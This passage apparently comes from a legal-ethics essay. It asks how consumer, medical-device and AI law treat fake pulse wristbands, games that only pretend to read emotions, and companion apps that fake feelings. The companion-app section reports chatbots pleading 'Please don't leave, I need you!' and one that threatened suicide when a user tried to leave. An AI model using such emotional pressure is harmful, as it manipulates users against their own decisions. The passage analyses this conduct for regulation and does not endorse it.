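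Medical-device law goes further by regulating the measurement itself. In the European Union, a medical device that takes measurements must be sufficiently accurate, and its maker may not claim functions it lacks. But a device is medical only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease. American regulators likewise leave most low-risk products alone if companies sell them only for relaxation or general wellness. A company can therefore avoid the strictest rules by describing its wristband as a relaxation aid, even though a user who feels a flutter in her chest may still check it.

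### A wristband, a game and a companion

#### The wristband

A company breaks consumer law if it sells a band as a pulse monitor when the band just taps at a steady 60 beats per minute, even if every customer feels better for wearing it. The company does nothing wrong if it instead describes the band on the box as producing "a slow, artificial beat that many people find soothing" and has evidence for that claim.

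The law protects users less when they are given the band instead of buying it. If a university hands out free bands and tells students that they track the pulse, consumer law doesn't apply because there is no sale. Rules on AI are unlikely to cover a fixed beat, and rules on medical devices don't cover a relaxation aid. Yet giving students the bands is more paternalistic than selling them. European data-protection law helps a little, because a student can demand a copy of her real pulse data if the university stores it. But the university normally has a month to reply, which is too slow to help a student who feels ill that night.

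Consumer law offers little basis for objecting to occasional false taps if the wearer agrees to them in advance and can see her true pulse at any time, because the company has told her the truth about what she is buying. The engineers' recommendation would still call for an outside certificate, which is sensible because few customers can judge for themselves whether hiding a fast pulse is safe.

#### The game

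A developer whose game only pretends to read stress may have fewer duties under the AI Act than one whose game actually reads it. If the game has no working emotion recognition, Article 50 does not require the developer to disclose any, and a player who enjoys the fake feature suffers no significant harm.

Consumer law fills most of that gap. If the box says "Reads your fear and adapts to it" and the game does not, the claim is unlawful even if players love the game, because it is a false statement about the main reason to buy it. The law offers less protection when the sensor works but the game secretly speeds up the heartbeat it plays back, though the moral objection is the same. The box may contain no false statement, so a buyer would have to argue that the developer left out something important to her decision to buy.

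#### The companion app

If a companion app responds to a user's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", the technique is manipulative under Article 5 of the EU AI Act and may well impair the user's decision to stay. But losing half an hour once is not significant harm, which the ban requires. A regulator would need evidence of how hundreds of such evenings affected people.

Consumer law may again be more useful. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission counted continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a consumer decision that unfair practices can distort. A user who stays because of a false plea has arguably made such a decision, whether or not staying harmed her.

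Two American states have laws on companion chatbots. New York's requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot is human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors. It also requires measures to prevent chatbots from producing content about suicide, which should cover a character that threatens to kill itself when a user tries to leave, as one woman's companion did. A milder plea to stay breaks neither the disclosure rules nor the suicide rule. Both laws chiefly protect users from mistaking a program for a person, but many users of these apps already know they are talking to a program and still respond to it emotionally.

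China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services go further and would bar providers from obstructing users who want to leave. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a ban on false emotions, because an inspector can send a chatbot 200 goodbyes and count the replies that try to keep the user there, without deciding whether the chatbot feels anything.

### Where the law forbids what ethics might allow

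Suppose a patient with panic disorder and her therapist want a heart monitor that sometimes shows a slower pulse than her own. She has agreed to this in general terms, the therapist checks her real readings, and a button switches the false ones off. The moral case for a false reading can hardly be stronger, but a European manufacturer would struggle to get the monitor approved, because a medical device that measures the pulse must do so accurately, even if the patient has agreed to false readings. The manufacturer could offer an openly artificial beat instead. If that didn't help her, she would have lost a treatment because of the law.

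The rule is still easy to defend, because other patients may borrow the monitor and a nurse in an emergency has to be able to trust its reading.

The AI Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A call-centre operator might welcome software that detects exhaustion in her voice and prompts her manager to give her a break, but under the Commission's guidelines, general stress monitoring doesn't count as a medical or safety reason. The ban applies even if she consents, and legislators had reason to distrust such consent, since few employees can safely refuse a request like this from an employer. The guidelines do allow call centres to detect anger in customers' voices, so her employer may find it easier to make angry customers sound calm to her than to act on an accurate reading of her own distress.
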